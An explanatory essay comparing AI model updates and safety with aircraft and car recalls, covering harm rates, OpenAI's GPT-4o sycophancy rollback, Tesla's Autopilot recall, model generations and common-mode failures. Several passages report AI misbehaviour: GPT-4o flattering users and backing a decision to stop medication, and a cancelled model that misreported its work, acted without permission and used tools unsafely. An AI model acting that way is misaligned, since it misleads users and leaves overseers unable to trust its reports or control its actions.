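Just as Boeing uses departures to calculate accident rates, an AI accident rate needs a count of the times people relied on the system for something dangerous, with a separate count for each kind of use. For medical advice, that might be the number of conversations about drug doses, and for agents, the number of commands that could change or delete something on a live system.

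Measuring harm per conversation would make AI look safer than it is, because the rate falls if small talk grows faster than serious questions, even when no answer has become safer. In the year to June 2025, ChatGPT's non-work messages grew eightfold and its work messages a little more than threefold.

The companies that run the chatbots have the data to count high-stakes use more accurately. OpenAI could presumably use its topic classifier to sort messages by stakes, as the Stanford group did with Claude. But the figures that companies release leave out much of the riskiest use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Anthropic gave the outside researchers who studied Claude about 250,000 conversations each, none of them from business accounts or from companies that build Claude into their own products. Hospitals, banks and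 firms that run agents on live systems mostly fall into these excluded groups. Chatterji and colleagues also left out users under 18 and conversations that users had deleted.

Even AI companies have only half the data needed to calculate a rate of harm. OpenAI can see that someone asked about a dose but usually not what happened afterwards, while the hospital that treats an overdose can't see the chat. Someone would have to link the two records, with the patient's permission. The death rate on American roads combines police crash reports with road agencies' traffic counts, neither of which depends on carmakers. For AI, only the companies whose safety would be measured have data on how much people use it.

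## Does updating every copy at once make repairs faster?

Once people know about a fault, the repair still has to reach every unit in service. Airlines and carmakers have to bring each machine to a mechanic, or a mechanic to each machine. A chatbot's provider can change it for everyone from its own computers. Central updates can cut delivery, the last part of the response time $D$, from years to about a day. They shorten the earlier parts much less, and the repair may still not work.

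### Changing a hosted model

A server-side update is a change a provider makes on its own computers that alters the product for all users without their having to do anything. It can affect several parts of a chatbot. When someone sends a message, the provider's software chooses which model will answer, a step called routing. It adds the system instructions, a text about how to behave that users normally don't see. The model then computes a reply from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Separate programs called filters may check the message or the reply and block it.

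The provider can change any of these parts on its own. Editing the system instructions is quick because they are only text, but new weights take longer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company takes an existing model, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then has it answer many prompts. Several "reward signals" score each answer, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI then tests the result and tries it on a small number of users before giving it to everyone. It made five major updates of this kind to its model GPT-4o in about a year.

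### Recalling a car

When an American carmaker finds a safety defect, it files a report with NHTSA and must mail owners a notice within 60 days. Owners then have to take the car to a dealer for a free repair. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), 61% of the cars that major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall, with yearly figures ranging from 52% to 69%. Recalls in those years covered 336 million vehicles, so well over 100 million repairs were probably still undone more than a year after they became available.

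The share of recalled cars that get repaired varies with the cars' age and with how long owners wait for a repair. In recalls between 2018 and 2022, owners had 84% of the cars repaired when the oldest model involved was at most three years old and 34% when it was four to nine years old, but 63% when it was at least ten. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing anyway, while older ones change hands and the maker loses track of them. Owners had about 80% of cars repaired when a repair was ready within 60 days, and about 50% when they had to wait a year.

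An over-the-air update is software that a manufacturer sends over a network to a device its owner already has. A car downloads the update over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection and usually installs it while parked. Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026) dates the first widely recognised over-the-air recall to 2014, when Tesla corrected voltage fluctuations that could start fires. NHTSA officials told the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that they see a growing number of recalls that carmakers can fix this way.

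It is uncertain how many more cars get repaired when the fix is sent over the air. TeslaMagz, an enthusiasts' site, puts the completion rate for over-the-air recalls close to 100%. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) lists best yearly rates of 91% for Tesla and 95% for Volvo, for recalls issued between 2014 and 2018. Not all of Tesla's recalls were over the air, and its cars were young, which raises completion rates for any kind of recall. The agency also warns against comparing rates between manufacturers. Over-the-air repair probably helps most with cars a few years old, whose owners seldom visit a dealer, as long as the car can still connect and software alone can fix the fault.

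### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within five days.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (the information ChatGPT keeps about a user), and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

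None of the checks before release stopped the update. OpenAI's standard question sets gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In the small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were concerned more with its tone and style than with flattery. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

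The trial could hardly have caught the model's flattery. OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model partly to earn, and flattery would raise those ratings. De Havilland's engineers made a comparable mistake with the Comet when they strengthened the cabin section they were about to test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users posted screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot supported delusions and destructive ideas, and Infobae (2026) describes a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system instructions, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the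 previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users had the old version again and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

The rollback was far faster than any vehicle recall, but ChatGPT also had far more users. Even if each of its 500 million weekly users came only once a week, about 70 million people used it each day, which adds up to about 280 million visits between Friday and Tuesday. A fault in two million cars, each driven every day, would take more than four months to reach that total. Most of the ChatGPT visits did no damage, but the speed of the rollback mainly made up for the number of people exposed.

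Flattery was also easy to notice, since one conversation was enough to reveal it. OpenAI could fix it without first understanding the cause, by going back to a version it knew was better. Airlines did something similar in November 2025, when they reinstalled earlier software on thousands of Airbus A320s.

If the older versions have the same weakness, the developer has to make a new repair. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it acknowledged that it was still working on how the model dealt with people in mental or emotional distress. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts and deployed an update on 3 October (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). The repair took about two months and was only partial. OpenAI reports that it cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%.

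After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to consider blocking a release over problems such as hallucination (confidently stating false things), deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI recognized that it had not given much attention to people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had become more common within a year.

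### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Between 2021 and 2023 NHTSA investigated whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. According to its report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. The other 467 fell into three patterns. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145 the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering. At least 13 crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot were fatal.

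Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 that covered 2,031,220 cars, and Fortune (2023) reported that it would make the repair by software update. The update had five parts:

- drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, so that turning the wheel by accident would switch off the whole system and slow the car noticeably;
- the car demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
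- it monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on;
- drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week;
- on two models, the warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

Critics immediately doubted the repair. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that older cars lacked adequate hardware for monitoring the driver and that new software could not make up for this. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said the recall didn't address why Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles.

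On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the repair had worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The crashes followed the same three patterns as before. NHTSA added in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), that its own tests with the cabin camera covered had found no difference in when the driver warnings began. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had done as little as it could.

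The letter also raises the problem that a software repair can be switched off or altered after installation, which is seldom true of a new mechanical part. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla itself had changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot. Because a company can improve or weaken a software repair after the recall, the regulator has to keep checking a product that may have changed since the last test.

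Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because it could have prevented many others. Only a crash rate per mile would show this, so NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the repair. It also asked when Tesla sent the update to each car and when the car installed it, since these dates can differ. In late August, nearly nine months after the recall, NHTSA was still collecting the evidence it needed to judge the repair, and Tesla needed until 4 September 2024 to hand over some attachments (NHTSA, 2024).

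Software updates can fix some faults much more easily than others. Actually Smart Summon lets Tesla owners move a parked car by phone, and some of the cars hit garage doors, gates and other vehicles. Tesla sent several updates to improve how the cars detect obstacles and blocked cameras. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that NHTSA closed its investigation of about 2.59 million cars in April 2026. The agency cited the updates and the rarity and mildness of the incidents, but said it had not ruled out a defect. The fault lay mostly in what the software detected, whereas Autopilot's problems came partly from how people behave when a machine does most of the driving.

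A simple formula separates delivering a repair from curing the fault. Suppose a repair reaches a share $c$ of the units in use and prevents a share $q$ of the failures in each. If all units get equal use, the share of failures that remains is

$$R = 1 - cq$$

| Repair | Reaches ($c$) | Prevents ($q$) | Failures that remain ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop recall with a complete cure | 61% | 100% | 39% |
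| Software update that half works | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI's update for users in distress | 100% | 65–80% | 20–35% |

The values of $q$ in the first two rows are assumptions. Under these assumptions, the slow recall does more good in the end, although the instant update does more in the first months. A company that can see that every car has the new software may also assume the problem is solved and stop investigating.

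### GPT-6 Luna

Central delivery spreads new faults as fast as it spreads repairs, as when a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. The new fault can also be smaller and come with an improvement elsewhere. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI made a model called GPT-6 Luna the default for ChatGPT's free users and those on its cheap Go plan. On 29 October it updated the model to give shorter, less flattering answers. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's addendum to the system card (the technical report that comes with a model), the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of the measures that OpenAI used. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, without figures in the text, but it did give its scores on health questions:

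| Test (higher is better) | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

HealthBench consists of realistic health conversations, which OpenAI scores against criteria written by doctors. Answers became about 12% shorter, from 3,361 characters on average to 2,970, and a shorter answer has less room for a warning or a follow-up question. But the main HealthBench score is adjusted for length, so brevity may not explain the whole decline. Chance probably doesn't explain it either, at least for mental health. The new MentalHealthBench score has a standard error (the typical size of random variation) of about 0.97 points. If the old score was equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about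 1.4 points, and the 3.05-point difference is more than twice that.

These losses are modest, and the new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. The specialist site Mixed, cited by Infobae, points out that OpenAI published no comparative results on how much less the new version flatters people, so the losses are hard to weigh against the gain.

Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI's tests detected the decline. OpenAI released the update anyway and published the scores, in line with its promise to disclose known limitations. It had also promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release, but this did not commit it to blocking every less accurate model. The scores come only from OpenAI, whose tests can also contain errors. In September 2026 it corrected the HealthBench results of another model, GPT-6 Astra, after finding that it had set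 up the test incorrectly, according to its change log (OpenAI, 2026).

The update reached free users, Go users and people who don't log in, who together make up most of ChatGPT's audience. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans got this less accurate version only as a fallback, when they used up their messages with the better model.

### Silent changes and copies that nobody can recall

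A car owner can ignore a recall letter, but someone who uses a hosted chatbot can't keep the old version and may not know that there is a new one. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. A user who had found the chatbot reliable on some subject had no reason to check it again. But leaving the decision to owners is one reason about two in five recalled cars go unrepaired for more than a year.

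Frequent updates also make it harder for outsiders to study a failure. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's everyday ChatGPT models included GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna and two versions of GPT-6 Luna. A researcher who tested the May model and took six months to publish would be describing a product that free users no longer had. A model's name doesn't always identify the version, either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna each had two versions, the July one in OpenAI's programming tool Codex and the August one in ChatGPT. The Comet investigators could raise the wreckage from the sea and test another aircraft of the same design. OpenAI can keep an old version and run it again, as its 2025 rollback shows, but outsiders can do so only if the company lets them.

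None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Paul Roetzer, who runs the training company Marketing AI Institute, remarked after the GPT-4o rollback that nobody could have rolled back an open model. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't change or withdraw the copies on other people's computers. It generally doesn't know who has them, so it can't write to the owners as a carmaker does, or calculate what share of copies have been replaced.

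Open-weight models avoid the problems of silent updates. Users can refuse a new version, and researchers can run the same files years later to check a finding. But this also means that if GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, people who had downloaded the flattering version could still be using it.

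## Does each new model generation bring back early accidents?

When a developer replaces a chatbot's model with a newly trained one, nobody has yet used the new model on a large scale, and faults repaired in the old model may return alongside new ones. Aircraft makers take a similar risk whenever they introduce a new type of aircraft, and accident records give some idea of how often early accidents come back and how much safety carries over from older types.

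### The A320's first four years

The Airbus A320 entered service in April 1988 as the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. Computers turn the pilots' commands into movements of the wings and tail, and they limit commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft. Three A320s crashed in the first four years.

On 26 June 1988, an Air France crew made a low pass at an air show in Habsheim, eastern France, in a new A320 carrying passengers, and hit the trees beyond the runway. Three of the 136 people on board died. Investigators concluded that the crew had flown too low and too slowly with the engines idling and applied power too late, although the captain disputed this. On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 came down short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. Its automatic flight system was in a mode that kept the engines at idle, and the pilots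 noticed too late that they were losing speed and height.

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the pilots most likely wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered the number in the wrong mode. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast as they intended. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked less alike.

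Airlines had only about 250 A320s at the end of 1991, and these had probably made fewer than a million flights. With three fatal crashes, that implies a rate of at least three per million flights. The A320's lifetime rate is 0.07, according to Boeing, which counts only fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft. Three crashes are few enough for chance to matter, but even the lowest early rate that fits them reasonably well, 0.6 per million, is about nine times the lifetime average.

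Other new types have not had such early accidents. The Boeing 777 flew for 18 years before its first fatal crash, and Boeing's count shows no aircraft destroyed for six types, including the Airbus A380 (the count leaves out the 2025 Air India crash of a Boeing 787). Recent replacements have had mixed results. The A320neo, a version of the A320 with new engines, has had 0.04 fatal hull losses per million departures, compared with 0.07 for older A320s, while the 737 MAX has had 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. The A320neo rate is based on one accident and the 737 MAX rate on two.

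### What the accident curves mix together

Boeing used to publish a chart of accident rates by the number of years since each generation of jets entered service. The 2005 edition plotted four generations over as many as 46 years. On charts like this, the rates are usually highest in the first year or two. Boeing dropped the chart in 2007, explaining that it had become misleading because many other factors had contributed to the curves.

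One of those factors is the date. A jet that entered service in 1959 was in its twentieth year in 1979, and by then the industry had changed. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015* lists improvements in simulators, airports, air traffic control, weather forecasting, and how airlines and authorities are run. A falling curve for one type therefore reflects both what people learned about that type and what they learned about flying in general.

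When an airline buys a new type of aircraft, its pilots are also all new to that aircraft. The Bangalore crash happened less than a year after Indian Airlines began flying the A320. An accident rate can't show whether the aircraft was harder to fly than older ones or only unfamiliar.

Accident rates also depend on which airlines fly an aircraft and where, and both can change as it ages. Second-generation jets such as the Boeing 727 had about 0.7 fatal accidents per million flights in their best years, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (2017). By 2016 their ten-year average was 1.86. Wear may explain part of the rise, but many of the jets still flying had probably also passed to smaller airlines in places with weaker oversight. Second-generation jets made only 0.2 million flights that year, so chance may also have contributed.

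### Safer with every generation

Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The rates below are ten-year averages from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026). The rates for the two older generations are from the last year in which each made more than a million flights, and those for the other two are from 2025.

| Generation | In service from | New features | Fatal accidents per million flights |
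|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and gauges, simple autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic engine control | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with built-in limits | 0.04 |

These averages don't show the early years separately. Airbus starts each curve only in the generation's tenth year, so it spreads the first three A320 crashes over a decade of flights. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It counts the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, as third-generation, so the MAX's crashes don't affect the newest group. But Boeing's table by aircraft type shows a similar trend. The 727 had 0.72 fatal hull losses per million departures over its whole life, compared with 0.08 so far for the 737s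 of the late 1990s.

A new type is often safer than the one it replaces, even if its first years are worse than its later ones, because it starts with much of what the industry has already learned. Regulators certify each new type against rules written after earlier accidents, including the cabin fatigue tests that became normal after the Comet crashes. Pilots can use Crew Resource Management in any aircraft. Designers also keep what worked, as when Airbus kept the third generation's displays and navigation computers in the A320 and added fly-by-wire.

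Some of the gains can be traced to particular features. The third generation introduced terrain warnings, and fatal crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer than in the second. Fatal losses of control were 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third, and Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* lists none for the fourth in the last decade. Airlines have flown the third and fourth generations side by side since 1988, so general progress in aviation can't explain all of the difference between them, though richer airlines may fly more of the newer aircraft.

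Someone still has to apply earlier safety lessons to each new generation. The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg had no ground-proximity warning system, although American regulators had required one on airliners since the 1970s.

### A new chatbot every two or three months

Aircraft types stay in service for decades. In 2015 airlines made about 270,000 flights with second-generation jets, 51 years after the first of them entered service. One of the accidents on Boeing's list for 2025 involved a 46-year-old 727 flown by a Colombian cargo airline. Third-generation jets still make 41% of the world's jet flights, 37 years after the fourth generation arrived.

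OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model for free users four times in 2026. OpenAI's HealthBench scores make it possible to compare the successive models:

| Default model | Introduced in 2026 | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | March | 49.6 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May | 51.4 | 22.9 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August | 53.3 | 28.7 | 44.1 |
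| GPT-6 Luna | October | 50.4 | 27.2 | 48.2 |

The August model was the default for 62 days, from 6 August to 7 October. OpenAI also made smaller changes, including a June update to GPT-5.5 Instant and the October update that made GPT-6 Luna less accurate. OpenAI's version numbers don't show how much of each model it trained from scratch, so some of these replacements may be closer to a new version of an existing aircraft than to a new type.

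Each of the three later models did better than the one before it on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. On the other two tests, the October model lost part of the May and August models' gains. The October scores come from a separate report, and OpenAI sometimes changes how it runs a test, so this loss is less certain than the earlier gains.

An aircraft type needs years to build up experience, so replacing it as often as an AI model would make little sense. ChatGPT does not need years, because its users send more messages in a day than the 998 million departures the world's jets have made since 1959.

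### Replacing models early or late

Whether a short life is too short depends on how quickly a model becomes safer after release. Suppose a new model starts with a harm rate $h_0$ and improves towards a settled rate $h_\infty$, and that the gap between them shrinks by 63% in every period of $\tau$ days. After $t$ days the rate is

$$h(t) = h_\infty + (h_0 - h_\infty)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

If the developer replaces the model after $T$ days, its average rate over that time is

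$$\bar{h} = h_\infty + (h_0 - h_\infty)\,\frac{\tau}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\right)$$

The average is close to the starting rate when $T$ is much shorter than $\tau$, and close to the settled rate when $T$ is much longer.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each have a product with a billion uses a day. Each company's first model starts at 10 harms per million uses and settles at 1. Developers improve, so each new model's harm rate is 10% lower than its predecessor's was at the same age. One company keeps its first model for 720 days, while the other replaces its model every 60 days and so uses twelve in that time.

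If exposure limits learning, the rate falls as fast as use accumulates. Suppose a billion uses close 63% of the gap, which makes $\tau$ one day. If delay limits learning, more use doesn't speed it up. Suppose $\tau$ is 180 days in that case.

| Average harms per million uses | One model for 720 days | Twelve models for 60 days each |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure limits learning | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| Delay limits learning | 3.21 | 5.17 |

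When exposure determines how quickly faults are found, the company that keeps replacing its model does about a third less harm. Each new model's bad period lasts only a few days, and the company then benefits from a better design. When delay determines this instead, the same company does about 60% more harm, because it withdraws every model before most of its faults have come to light. The 10% improvements are too small to make up for starting again each time.

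Each aircraft type accumulates flights slowly, so a long service life lowers its average accident rate. If a type needs a million flights to close 63% of the gap between its starting and settled rates, and makes 250,000 a year, $\tau$ is four years. With the same starting and settled rates and no improvement between types, the average accident rate is 8.1 if each type is replaced after two years and 2.2 if it is kept for thirty.

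Chatbots probably have some faults that are found quickly and others that are found slowly. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but OpenAI's 2025 update for users in mental distress took about as long as the August 2026 model remained the default. Harm from a wrong drug dose may take far longer to trace to a chatbot. Serious faults tend to be found slowly, so the second row of the table seems the better guide to high-stakes use.

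### Which gains survive retraining?

The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that everything people learned about a model disappears when its successor arrives. A developer keeps its tests, its filters and its engineers' experience, though the model's own good behaviour is less certain to carry over.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal account based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to do a task halfway, but it was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission,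 and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when the work gets difficult. Training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks may well teach it to keep going when it should stop and ask. If so, OpenAI still knew how to make a restrained model, but making this one more persistent also made it less restrained.

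OpenAI had seen a similar problem earlier in the year. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in programming work GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, although this remained rare. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Without published rates for both models, it is hard to tell whether Astra was much worse or OpenAI had become stricter.

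An aircraft designer can copy a warning system into the next aircraft type and check that it is there. A model's habit of asking permission exists only as a pattern in its weights, and further training can unintentionally weaken it. In the Astra case, OpenAI's ability to detect the fault before release did carry over.

A developer can also keep a safeguard outside the weights, such as written instructions that pass unchanged to the next model, though that model may not follow them equally well. OpenAI used to add cautious instructions to stop its models from overwriting users' files during programming work. For GPT-5.6 it trained the caution into the model instead, hoping the model would need less supervision. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and the same at finishing a difficult task without overwriting anything.

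Some gains have survived several rounds of training. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model will obey them. On the harder of two OpenAI tests using known attacks, scores rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.57 for GPT-5.2, 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI tests for these attacks with every release, and resisting them probably makes a model less useful to a smaller degree than asking permission does.

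Most replacements improve some things and worsen others. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but it was worse at keeping gore out of its answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users, did worse on gore, sexual content and self-harm. The self-harm result came from long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tested the model on real users. It released the model and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

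These tests may also make new models look better than they are. OpenAI builds many of them from cases that earlier models handled badly, including conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. A new model with as many faults, but different ones, would score better on such a test than the earlier model whose failures were used to build it. The scores are therefore good evidence about whether old faults have returned, but not about whether the new model has introduced others.

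OpenAI has a way to reduce this problem. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a sample of real conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the last reply in each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. This tests a new model on some of the situations the old one met in use without putting anyone at risk, a little like testing the Comet's fuselage in the Farnborough water tank. OpenAI forecast about 40% more forbidden sexual content (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%) and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health (0.02% instead of 0.03%), with no clear change elsewhere. But the test will miss problems that arise when people ask the new model to do things they never asked of the old one, and harm that builds up over many replies.

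The calculation can be extended by assuming that delay limits learning and that each new model keeps a fixed share of the reduction in harm its predecessor achieved. If the share is half, the twelve short-lived models average 4.4 harms per million uses, compared with 3.2 for the single model. If it is 90%, they average 3.0. The break-even share is about 85%, and it would be lower if each new model improved on the last by more than 10%. OpenAI's published scores don't count people harmed, so they can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT is above or below the break-even share.

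## What happens when every copy has the same fault?

The harm rates calculated so far are averages, and two products with the same average can do very different amounts of harm on their worst days. In a common-mode failure, many units fail together from one shared cause, such as a flaw in their design or software. Aircraft of one type share a design, and copies of an AI model share everything the model learned in training.

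### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose a million units are in use and each fails, on average, one day in a million. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they are identical and fail only when a single event affects them all, then all million fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years, with no failures in between. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but only the shared failure can overwhelm every repair shop and hospital at once.

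Shared faults also make a clean record less reassuring. To show with 95% confidence that a unit's daily chance of failure is below one in a million, a company needs about three million days of use without a failure. A million units that fail independently provide that in three days. If every unit reacts to the same events in the same way, a day's use of all million units counts as one trial, and the company would need about 8,200 years.

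Chatbots are somewhere in between. A billion people type different questions, so mass use is a good way to find faults that particular questions trigger. It is a poor way to find faults that appear only when something rare happens to every user at once, such as the loss of a data centre, a bad update like CrowdStrike's or a deliberate attack.

Engineers measure the problem with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. Karl Fleming introduced it in the 1970s for nuclear reactors, which have backup pumps in case one fails. If each of two pumps fails with probability $q$ when needed, and $\beta$ is the beta factor, the chance that both fail is about

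$$P = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

For pumps that each fail once in a thousand times:

| Beta factor | Chance that both pumps fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

At a beta factor of 10%, adding a third pump barely helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures that disable every pump at once. Safety standards suggest values between about 0.5% and 10% for industrial hardware. Identical copies of a program share its mistakes, so their beta factor for those mistakes is close to 100%. A backup server running the same model protects a hospital if a machine breaks, but does very little if the model gives a wrong answer.

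### Grounding a fleet

When one aircraft fails because of its design, every other aircraft of that type is suspect. Regulators can then ground the type, forbidding airlines to fly it until someone has found and repaired the fault.

| Aircraft and date | Deaths in the accidents that led to it | Aircraft grounded | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, April 1954 | 56 | Fewer than 20 | Early versions never returned | Metal fatigue in the cabin |
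| DC-10, June 1979 | 273 | About 140 in the US | Five weeks | Maintenance damage to an engine mount |
| Boeing 787, January 2013 | 0 | 50 | Just over three months | Overheating batteries |
| Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | 346 | 387 | 20 months in the US | Software that relied on one sensor |

Copies of a machine can share a fault that comes from maintenance rather than design. An engine tore off a DC-10 during take-off from Chicago because airline mechanics had cracked the engine's mount while using a forklift to remove the engine and mount together. Inspectors then found similar cracks in other DC-10s whose mechanics had used the same shortcut.

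The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

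On 28 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The next morning, another crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft without that help. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Within ten days Boeing and the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had reminded pilots how to cut the power to the tail. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the MAX could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off. The pilots cut the power but could not move the tail by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS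 pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA let it fly again on 18 November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The grounding lasted so long partly because reviewers also examined other systems and found more problems. Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023.

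Every Boeing 737 MAX had the fault, but only a bad sensor triggered it, and sensors failed on one aircraft at a time. The first crash gave Boeing and the FAA 132 days to prevent the second, though they did not use that time well enough. When a single event triggers a fault in every unit at once, no earlier accident gives a warning.

### The A320 recall

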